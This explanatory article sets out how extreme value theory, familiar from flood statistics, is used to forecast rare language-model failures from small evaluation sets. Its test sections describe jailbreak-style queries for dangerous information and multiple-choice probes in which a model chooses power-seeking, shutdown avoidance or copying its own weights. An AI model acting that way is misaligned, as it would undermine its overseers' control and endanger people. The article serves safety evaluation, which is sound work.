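# When extrapolating rare AI failures from tests to deployment breaks down, and what flood statistics shows about it

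## Why must the rarest failures of an AI model be extrapolated?

Before a company releases a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it tests the model on an evaluation set of m inputs and checks the replies for behavior it wants to rule out, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. After release, the model receives n inputs. This number, the deployment scale, is usually far larger than m, so the company has to extrapolate, or estimate beyond the range of its data, to know how common and how severe the rarest failures will be in use. Hydrologists have worked on the same problem for about a century. They use a few decades of river measurements to estimate the size of a flood that comes once in 100 or 10,000 years. They rely on a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which researchers now also use to make forecasts for language models.

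AI models receive far more queries in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. ChatGPT users alone were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That figure is probably out of date, since ChatGPT has grown. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and an OpenAI employee put the number at 1.2 billion a few months later (quoted in Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026).

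Some tests are much larger than a few thousand queries. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, in which the company replays real conversations using a model it has not yet released. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. One day of ChatGPT messages at the mid-2025 rate is still about 1,900 times that number, and a year of them is about 700,000 times. This multiple, n divided by m, is the extrapolation ratio. It would be higher for any single model, because the 1.3 million conversations came from four successive releases.

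A test can miss a failure because users ask for different things than the testers did. Jones and colleagues point out that it can also miss one when the test inputs and users' inputs differ only in number. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak might fail in thousands of test attempts and then work at least once in the first million attempts after release.

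### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs m test conversations and finds no failure at all. Let r be the true failure rate. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − r)^m. A high r would make a clean result very unlikely, so the result counts as evidence against high values of r. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%:

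(1 − r)^m = 0.05

m · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, which leaves r ≈ 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With a million clean test conversations, the bound is 3 in a million. A model that failed at that rate would produce 3,000 failures in a billion replies, or 7,500 a day at 2.5 billion replies a day. The true number could also be zero, and a developer can't tell from a clean test which is the case. To lower the bound to one failure per billion replies, the developer would need three billion clean test conversations, more than ChatGPT handled in a day in mid-2025. The grader would also have to judge every reply correctly, because a missed failure counts as a pass.

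OpenAI warns that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a run of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5%, yet a billion conversations would contain around 100 cases. OpenAI says its method is practical only for behaviors that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at exactly that rate would occur some 12,500 times in a day of 2.5 billion messages. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used a higher threshold for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had seen before. It registered in advance a prediction that no new kind would appear at or above about 0.003% of traffic, or one case in 33,000.

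Developers can also search for the worst cases, for instance by having a program optimize prompts until one of them makes the model fail. This is worth doing, but it shows only that a failure is possible, not how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues observe that such a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and that it can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place.

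### The flood engineer's version

A dam's designers are likely to have only 50 to 100 years of measurements, but the dam has to survive a flood far rarer than any in that record. Engineers describe such floods by their return period, the average time between floods of at least a given size. When conditions are constant, the return period in years is 1 divided by the probability of a flood at least that large in any one year. So each year, a river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing its 100-year flood level.

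A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, though the name leads many people to think that such floods arrive on a schedule. The chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so a house on the edge of the 100-year flood zone has a 26% chance of flooding within 30 years. Over a century the chance is 63%. Because the risk builds up over time, designers who want a dam to stand for 100 years with no more than a 1% chance of meeting a flood too big for it must design for the 10,000-year flood, which is far beyond the record.

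For language models, return periods can be measured in replies instead of years. A failure with a return period of ten million replies happens about once every six minutes at 29,000 messages a second.

All of this assumes that the yearly chance stays at 1%. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the process producing the data keeps the same probability distribution over time. A new reservoir upstream or a warmer climate can make the assumption false, and hydrologists disagree about what to do then.

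Hydrologists cannot estimate a return period much longer than their flood record without a model. The usual rule for reading return periods directly from the data assigns the largest of N yearly values a return period of N + 1 years (Matsinos 2024, *Extreme-value Statistics*). The biggest flood in a 50-year record therefore counts as a 51-year flood, even if its true return period is 20 or 500 years. Wyncoll, in *In the extreme*, describes coastal engineers who have 30 years of sea levels and must estimate a 100-year level. Wyncoll notes that statisticians normally advise against extrapolating trends at all, but nobody can wait several more decades for the data.

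Engineers have sometimes avoided the calculation by constructing a worst case. For the lower Mississippi, a US federal commission in 1956 combined storms from 1937, 1938 and 1950. It made one 10% wetter, moved another 90 miles and rotated it, and set the storms three days apart. This gave engineers a specific flood to build levees against, but no estimate of how often such a flood would occur. Finding a jailbreak with an optimizer likewise doesn't show how often it would occur in deployment.

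### Describing the tail

If a model passes every pass-or-fail test, the results can't bound its failure rate more tightly than the rule of three allows, because a million passes are a million identical observations. A river gauge, by contrast, records a different height each year, and the pattern among the high but harmless years is evidence about the disastrous ones. To extrapolate in the same way, an AI developer needs a measurement that varies from input to input even when nothing goes wrong.

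Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability p, the probability that one sampled reply to a given input shows the behavior in question. A model may refuse one dangerous request 99 times in 100 and another 999,999 times in a million. A single sampled reply to either request will probably be a refusal, but their values of p differ by a factor of 10,000. Small values matter because they add up over many inputs. If each of a million inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

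The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rarest, most extreme values. The survival function S(x) is the fraction of cases whose value exceeds x. For yearly floods, S at the 100-year level is 0.01. The tail quantile for n is the value x that only one case in n exceeds, so S(x) = 1/n, and the 100-year flood is the tail quantile for n = 100. For a language model, the tail quantile of p at n = 10,000 is the 99.99th percentile of p, which gives a fair idea of how risky the riskiest of 10,000 inputs is likely to be.

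A developer can be nearly certain that deployment will bring inputs riskier than any in the evaluation set. If m test inputs and n deployment inputs all come independently from the same distribution, and no two have the same p, each is equally likely to have the highest p. The riskiest input is therefore a deployment input with probability n/(m + n), which is 99.9% for a million test inputs and a billion deployment inputs. A more general formula in Matsinos's review gives the expected number of deployment inputs riskier than any tested, which here is about 1,000.

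This reasoning requires no knowledge of the tail's shape, but it doesn't show how much riskier those 1,000 inputs will be than the worst test input. The difference could be slight or a factor of a thousand. To estimate it, the developer needs a theory of how tails continue beyond the test data.

### The extreme value theorem

In 1928, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the central result about the largest of many random draws, and Boris Gnedenko later proved it in full. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw is no greater than x. The largest of n independent draws is no greater than x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^n. As n grows, F(x)^n approaches 0 for every x below the distribution's upper limit. This limit is uninformative, so the theorem is about the maximum after it is shifted and rescaled by suitable constants for each n. If the distribution of the rescaled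 maximum converges to a non-trivial distribution, that distribution has one of three forms, whatever F is.

The University of Bologna lecture *Extreme value theory* sets out the three forms and the kinds of data that lead to each:

- A bounded tail has a hard upper limit. Uniform and beta distributions lead to this form, which statisticians call Weibull.
- An exponential tail has no limit, but extremes become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Normal, lognormal, gamma and exponential distributions all lead here, to the Gumbel form.
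- A heavy tail falls off more slowly, as a power of x, so that enormous values remain a real possibility. Pareto and Cauchy distributions lead to this form, called Fréchet.

A single formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, covers all three:

G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets the location and σ the scale. The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines the type of tail, which is bounded when ξ is negative and heavy when it is positive. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast with what they call the Gumbel-tail method, which assumes this case for a transformed version of p.

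Extrapolation depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. A companion theorem from the 1970s covers all values above a high threshold, not just maxima, and has the same shape parameter. We can use it to calculate how far above the threshold a level must be to be 10, 1,000 or a million times rarer than the threshold. The distances below are in units of the tail's scale parameter.

| Type of tail | 10 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | 1,000,000 times rarer |
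|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.3) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.3) | 3.3 | 23 | 207 |

For events ten times rarer, the heavy tail extends twice as far out as the bounded one, a difference that noise in a short record can easily hide. For events a million times rarer, it extends 63 times as far out.

The theorem narrows the choice to one family of curves, but the analyst still has to estimate ξ from the few largest observations. Wyncoll is thus too generous in arguing that estimates from these models "can therefore be trusted as they have a strong theoretical foundation". Matsinos also names two conditions for the theorem. All the measurements must come from one distribution, which rules out any change over time, and they must be statistically independent. Daily peaks of air pollution aren't independent, because whatever causes the pollution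 lasts for days. Jailbreak attempts may not be independent either, since users can copy a prompt that worked for somebody else.

The theorem also describes only the limit as n grows without end, and it does not specify how much data is enough. For some distributions, the limit is a poor approximation even in very large samples. With normally distributed draws, the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so going from a thousand draws to a million roughly halves it. Jones and colleagues concede that an evaluation set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and they could not tell from the theorem whether theirs is.

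Whether such forecasts work must therefore be judged partly from experience, and hydrologists have far more of it. By Matsinos's account, extreme value theory was first applied to a practical problem in 1941, when Emil Gumbel studied floods on the Rhône. In February 1953 a North Sea storm tide killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, and the Dutch rebuilt and extended their sea defences in line with predictions from the theory. Hydrologists have since been able to check such estimates against public measurements from thousands of gauges. Forecasts for language models have no comparable record. Jones and colleagues checked theirs on simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, because a realistic trial would have required generating millions to billions of queries. The logs that could show whether the forecasts hold at full scale are private to the companies that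 run the models.

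## How is a tail forecast for a language model made?

The Gumbel-tail method starts from an evaluation set in which nothing may have gone wrong and estimates how risky the riskiest of n deployment inputs will be. Jones and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every input in the evaluation set.
2. Turn each p into a risk score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
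3. Rank the scores and estimate, for each one, the fraction S of inputs that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, and turn the score at that point back into a probability.

The closest earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated only how often a small model would produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) next, given a string of random tokens. Jones and colleagues wanted forecasts for whole replies to requests that a person might plausibly send.

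### Estimating p for one input

The obvious way to find p is to send the same input many times and count the bad replies. This turns up failures that a single reply would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

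Counting requires many replies when p is small. Measuring a p of one in a million takes several million replies for one input and several billion for 1,000 inputs. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore used substitutes that need no sampling. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability that the model will write exactly that sentence, and one run of the model computes all the token probabilities.

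For each dangerous question, they wrote one short sentence that answers it and took p to be the probability that the model would produce that sentence. These probabilities are tiny. If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a 25% chance, the probability of the whole sentence is about one in a million. It also understates how likely the model is to reveal the information, because it leaves out every other wording of the answer. Their other substitute was the probability of the sentence's key word alone, given the words before it. This corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply, and the values are much higher.

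Angell and colleagues count the fixed sentence as a limitation of the method. Their own sampling technique can measure a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. An accurate forecast for one sentence is evidence that the extrapolation works, but a developer can't learn from it how often the model will give dangerous help.

### Turning probabilities into a straight line

A probability can't exceed 1, but a rising straight line eventually passes any limit, so neither p nor log p is safe to extrapolate in a straight line. As p goes from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and the risk score ψ rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. Every score on an extrapolated line therefore converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Inputs with p = 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.99 have scores of −2.2, 0.37 and 4.6.

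The next step is to estimate each score's survival probability S, the chance that a random input scores higher. Jones and colleagues don't state their rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the points on the published Jones graph match S = i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest of m scores. Hydrologists use the same rule to estimate return periods from flood records. With 1,000 test inputs, S is 1/1,001 for the highest score and 10/1,001 for the tenth highest, so the ten points run from about the top 0.1% of inputs to the top 1%.

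An ordinary least-squares regression then finds the a and b that minimize the squared errors in log S. The fit deliberately excludes the scores of the other 990 inputs, because the shape of the main body of a distribution can be a poor guide to its tail. But ten points are a small sample, so another evaluation set of the same size would give a somewhat different line.

At the tail quantile Q(n), the survival is 1/n by definition, so the forecast follows from the line in two steps:

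log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer, so Q(n) rises with n. Jones and colleagues mistakenly print the second formula with log n − b in place of log n + b; Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. Undoing the transformation turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Therefore −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), a power law, so every tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor.

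### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 inputs and finds that the top 1-in-100 input has p = 0.000001 and the top 1-in-1,000 input has p = 0.0001. If the developer had sampled only one reply to each input, the test would have found no failures more than 99% of the time.

For these two inputs, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 divided −ln p by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase will divide it by 1.5 again.

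| Number of inputs, n | −ln p at the tail quantile | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 (forecast) |
| 10,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.16 (forecast) |

The formula gives the same answers. The line through the two measured points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. At n = 100,000, log n is 11.5, so Q is −1.41 and p is 0.017. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 0.996.

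The forecast rises more and more slowly. Going from 100 inputs to 1,000 multiplied p by 100, while going from one million to ten million multiplies it by only 2.5. A straight line in log p would have kept multiplying p by 100 for every tenfold increase in inputs, reaching certainty at 100,000 inputs and an impossible probability of 100 at a million.

But the forecast approaches 1 as n grows, so the method assumes that nothing caps p at a lower value. If safety training kept p below 10% for every input, the forecast would still pass 10% at a few million inputs and keep rising.

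### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest p among n deployment inputs, which is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone will try. They forecast it as the tail quantile of p for n, as in the table. The true value depends on which inputs happen to arrive, so even a forecast from a perfect line would be off by some amount.

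The behavior frequency is the fraction of inputs whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. It matters most to a developer who worries about prompts that reliably produce the behavior. The forecast frequency is 1/n, where n is the number of inputs at which the line reaches the threshold. In the worked example, the line reaches p = 0.5 at about 2.4 billion inputs, so the forecast is that about one input in 2.4 billion would produce the behavior at least half the time.

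The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one reply shows the behavior when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single input is risky, because small probabilities add up. In the worked example, the riskiest of a million inputs has a p of around 0.065, but the aggregate risk is 73% on average, even counting only the riskiest 1% of inputs. Nearly two thirds of the expected failures come from about a thousand inputs with p between 0.0001 and 0.017, and a developer who looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss all of them.

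Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by simulation. They draw a random percentile for each of the n inputs. If the percentile falls within the range of the evaluation set, they use the p measured there, and if it falls in the top 1/m, they read p off the extended line. They then combine the n values of p with the formula.

### Tests on dangerous information

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues discarded any query that contained the answer's key word, because a real attacker would not know it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

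They then divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the highest p in the matching deployment set and compared the forecast with the true value.

The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the risk scores in the evaluation set, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. This fit depends mostly on typical inputs, so the comparison shows how much using only the tail improves the forecast. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate set of multiple-choice tests.

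| Test | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. Jones and colleagues also report that the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk came within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

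In one setting, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 and found that 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. More test data generally helped. Going from 100 evaluation queries to 1,000 cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method, but by only 0.08 for the log-normal fit. This difference would be expected if larger sets reach further into the tail, because the log-normal fit makes little use of the additional extreme values.

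The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk, at least on these queries.

To forecast behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues used the key-word probabilities, because the probabilities of full sentences were almost never high enough to cross a threshold. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each question, set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and made a forecast only when fewer than one in m of all queries crossed the threshold. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the log-normal ones by a factor of about 4,500. Small errors in the score cause large errors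 in frequency. With the slope of the worked example, an error of 0.4 in the score makes the frequency wrong by a factor of ten.

Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, measured in orders of magnitude. It barely improved the log-normal fit, because that fit's errors come mainly from a wrong shape rather than from chance. A developer with only one evaluation set can't do this averaging.

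The aggregate-risk tests used 1,000 queries to forecast risk in deployments of up to 500,000. Each question had at most 100,000 queries, so deployments larger than that contained repeats. The repeats added chances to fail but no queries more extreme than those already in the pool, so these deployments are a weaker test of the tail than their size suggests.

### Sampling real replies

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the fixed sentences. They sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. If fewer than ten queries for a substance gave any such reply, they sampled 500 replies per query. They excluded any substance for which a query in a first batch of 100 had reached p = 0.5, because a developer would not need a forecast for it.

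The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest p was below 0.5 in testing and above it in deployment. The log-normal fit could not be used because too many queries had no bad replies.

The error of 0.17 is a tenth of the 1.7 in the main experiments, but the two are on different scales. With 100 replies, the smallest measurable p above zero is 0.01, so a forecast can be off by only two orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the sentence probabilities could be off by far more. This experiment adds evidence that the tail is still roughly straight when p measures something closer to real harm. Jones and colleagues found that many of the plotted tails, though not all, were straight at large n.

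Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which model should generate attack queries. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a more expensive one, and wants the model that will produce the single most effective query. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts picked correctly 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues noticed in this test that the forecasts tended to be too high, and that the error grew as the extrapolation got longer. Schwarzer and Niekum later traced a bias of this kind to the way the method ranks the ten points and fits the line.

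### Tests on misaligned choices

The other main set of tests examined whether system prompts might make bad behavior more likely by accident. A system prompt is a block of instructions that sets a language model's role and tone, and companies that build products on a model usually give it one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones. Jones and colleagues combined each prompt with multiple-choice questions and took p to be the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

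Forty-one questions were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. Each question offered one misaligned and one acceptable option. In one, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data for existing policies or create new ones. Creating new policies counts as seeking power, which is debatable because many people would see nothing wrong with either choice.

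The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The gap was narrower on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed p above 0.5, with errors of 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. These are the cases where a developer would need a forecast, because the test has not yet shown a problem. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure of a trait, the two methods did about equally well.

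The Gumbel-tail method had a much clearer advantage in forecasting what fraction of system prompts would make the model choose a misaligned answer. Its average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with about four for the log-normal fit.

These results show that the extrapolation can work for ordinary use as well as for attacks. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would seek power in practice. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are synthetic and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

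### Why expect a Gumbel tail?

The extreme value theorem allows three kinds of tail, and the method assumes one of them. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training. A language model's log-loss on new text falls as a power law in the computing power used to train it. Log-loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text, so a graph of log(−log p) against the log of computing power is close to a straight line.

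Picking the riskiest of n inputs is also a crude form of optimization. Each extra input is another chance to find a higher p, just as each extra training step is another chance to lower the loss. If the same pattern holds, −log(−log p) for the riskiest input should rise linearly with log n. The maximum score rises this way when the scores have an exponential tail, which leads to the Gumbel distribution.

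The straight line in log S then follows from the Gumbel formula. If scores have a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the survival function is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

so the slope a is −1/β and the intercept b is μ/β.

The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Training adjusts a model step by step to lower its loss, whereas drawing more inputs at random involves no such guidance. The Gumbel class also includes distributions such as the normal, whose log survival function bends downward over any range that a test could cover. The experiments provide better support, because straight lines predicted the larger query sets fairly well.

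Even that evidence concerns a model and a set of prompts together. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern may depend more on how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset than on how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. In the main tests, a single set of instructions produced all the queries for a given substance. Real users' queries are more varied, so a straight tail in these tests does not guarantee one in real traffic.

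### Limits

Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or from a small trial release, and they hope that past queries will often resemble future ones. They acknowledge that this might fail because attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does, and because users find new tasks for it as it becomes more capable. None of their experiments tested such a shift.

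Schwarzer and Niekum split this requirement in two. The tail must stay straight up to the deployment scale, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of input that produce the highest scores in deployment. The second condition can fail even when the test inputs are drawn from the right distribution, because an evaluation set of 1,000 will probably contain no example of a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 inputs.

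Forecasts of worst-query risk have also been tested only up to an extrapolation ratio of 900, from 100 queries to 90,000. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as in any of these tests, though Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries need "only slightly more extrapolation" on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the upward bias they noticed keeps growing with distance, it will be larger over six orders of magnitude, and a slight bend in the line that goes unnoticed over three may matter a great deal.

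They suggest that developers could continue the forecast after release. A developer would track the highest p in real traffic, refit the line as more data came in, and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. This would shorten the extrapolation and reduce the problem of changing inputs, but developers would have to measure p on live queries, which takes a lot of compute for any behavior that needs repeated sampling.

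The method also gives no uncertainty estimate, and Jones and colleagues list adding one among the improvements still to make. A developer who follows the five steps gets a single number, such as p = 0.017, and can't tell whether the true value is likely to be between 0.01 and 0.03 or between 0.0001 and 0.5.

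## How much error comes from a short record alone?

Even if the tail is exactly straight and the test inputs come from the same distribution as users' inputs, the Gumbel-tail forecast will be off, because it depends on the ten highest scores in one random sample. Statisticians call this sampling error, and a short formula gives its size for an exponential tail.

### The standard error of a tail forecast

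Let the tail have scale σ, so that raising the score by σ·ln 10 makes inputs ten times rarer. Take the k highest of m scores and measure how far each exceeds the next score down, the (k + 1)-th. These excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean σ, so their average is an estimate of σ, with a standard error of σ/√k. About k/m of all inputs score above the starting point, and the 1-in-n level is a further σ·ln(kn/m) up. The forecast multiplies any error in σ by the same logarithm, which gives

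standard error ≈ σ·ln(kn/m)/√k

The formula omits the uncertainty in the starting point itself, which is small by comparison when n is much larger than m.

In the worked forecast, the line had a slope of −5.68, so σ is 1/5.68, or 0.176. With k = 10, m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, kn/m is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. Dividing that by √10 gives 2.2, so the standard error is 2.2σ, or 0.38. The forecast score was −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.017. One standard error either way gives scores from −1.79 to −1.02, or probabilities from about 0.0025 to 0.06. Two standard errors give probabilities from about 0.0002 to 0.15.

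In a forecast of frequency, the same error of 2.2σ in the score becomes a factor of e^2.2, or about 9. The forecast that one input in 100,000 will exceed p = 0.017 is therefore compatible with a true frequency of one in 11,000 or one in 890,000. For the forecast that one input in 2.4 billion will exceed p = 0.5, one standard error changes the frequency by a factor of about 200.

Both figures are optimistic for the Gumbel-tail method. Fitting ten points by least squares gives a standard error about 50% or more above that from averaging their excesses. The riskiest of n deployment inputs also varies by chance around the tail quantile, with a standard deviation of 1.3σ, and more testing doesn't reduce this variation.

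### Where the noise comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast for the riskiest deployment input into parts:

- a noise term, which remains even when every assumption holds
- a curvature term, for a tail that bends
- an occupancy term, for a rare, high-risk kind of input that turns up in deployment but not in the test
- a gap term, which applies only if test and deployment inputs come from different distributions

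The noise term is the tail's local slope (σ, for an exponential tail) multiplied by a random number. The distribution of that number depends on k, the extrapolation ratio and how the analyst ranks the scores, but not on the model. Two models with the same slope therefore have equally noisy forecasts, and training can reduce the noise only by reducing the slope.

The noise doesn't average out to zero, because of how the method places its ten points. It assigns each score an estimated survival probability, which hydrologists call a plotting position. Its rule, i/(m + 1), gives the Weibull positions, which are right on average. Over many evaluation sets of 1,000 inputs, the true survival probability of the highest score averages exactly 1/1,001.

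But the line goes through values of log S, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Suppose the highest scores in two evaluation sets have true survival probabilities of 1 in 5,000 and 9 in 5,000. Their average is 1 in 1,000, which gives a −log S of 6.9. The separate values of −log S are 8.5 and 6.3, which average 7.4.

Schwarzer and Niekum call −log S the depth of a score. The highest of 1,000 scores has an average depth of 7.49, roughly that of a 1-in-1,800 input, but the Weibull rule plots it at 6.91. The tenth highest is hardly affected, since its average depth is 4.66 and the rule plots it at 4.61. The rule therefore makes the top score look less extreme than it usually is. As a result, the fitted scores rise too fast with depth, and the forecast tends to be too high.

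We can calculate the size of this bias from the known averages of ranked exponential values. With ten points out of 1,000, the estimate of σ is at least 21% too high on average. At n = 100,000, the forecast of the tail quantile is too high by at least 1.4σ. If the true p were 0.017, the average forecast score would correspond to a p of at least 0.04.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that for k = 10 the bias is upward at every extrapolation ratio. Other plotting positions can reduce or remove the bias, but not the random spread. Irving Gringorten's 1963 rule for flood-type data, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), plots the highest of 1,000 scores at a depth of 7.49, which is its correct depth on average. Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on the bias as a margin of safety, because its size changes with k, the extrapolation ratio and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one of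 known size to an unbiased forecast.

### Short records in simulated rivers and climates

Hydrologists have measured sampling error by simulating flow records from a known distribution, so that they can compare estimates with the true flood levels. In *Estimates of Extremes in the Best of All Possible Worlds*, Van Nooijen and Kolechkina (2012) fitted a Gumbel distribution to annual flows of the Nile, which gave a location of 838.2 and a scale of 156.0. They then drew artificial records from that distribution, 1,000 each of 20, 50 and 100 years. They fitted a Gumbel distribution to each record and compared the resulting estimates of rare levels with the true ones.

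These conditions are favorable because the years are independent, nothing changes over time, and the analyst knows the right family of curves. The estimates still varied considerably. The true 1-in-1,000 level is 1,916, and the standard error from the standard large-sample formula is about 200 for a 20-year record, 130 for 50 years and 90 for 100 years. An engineer whose estimate from 20 years of data was one standard error too low would build for a flood that actually comes about once in 270 years.

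Van Nooijen and Kolechkina conclude that an accurate estimate of a 1-in-k level probably needs at least k observations, but this rule is stricter than their own experiment supports. With 100 years of data, the standard error of the estimated 1-in-1,000 level is under 5%, which is good enough for many purposes. For a language model, the rule would leave no room for extrapolation, since a forecast for a billion inputs would need a billion tests.

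Their Nile fit gives a better reason for caution. When they estimated the shape of the tail from the data, they got a bounded distribution with a ceiling of about 1,650. If the analyst assumes a Gumbel tail instead, the same record gives a 1-in-1,000 level of 1,916, which is impossible under the bounded distribution.

Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, tested fits in which the shape is unknown. They simulated the climate of a planet covered by ocean. Because its weather is statistically the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, they could join results from separate places into one record of almost 13,000 years. They cut this record into short pieces, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the wettest day of each year in each piece, and compared the results with a fit to the whole record.

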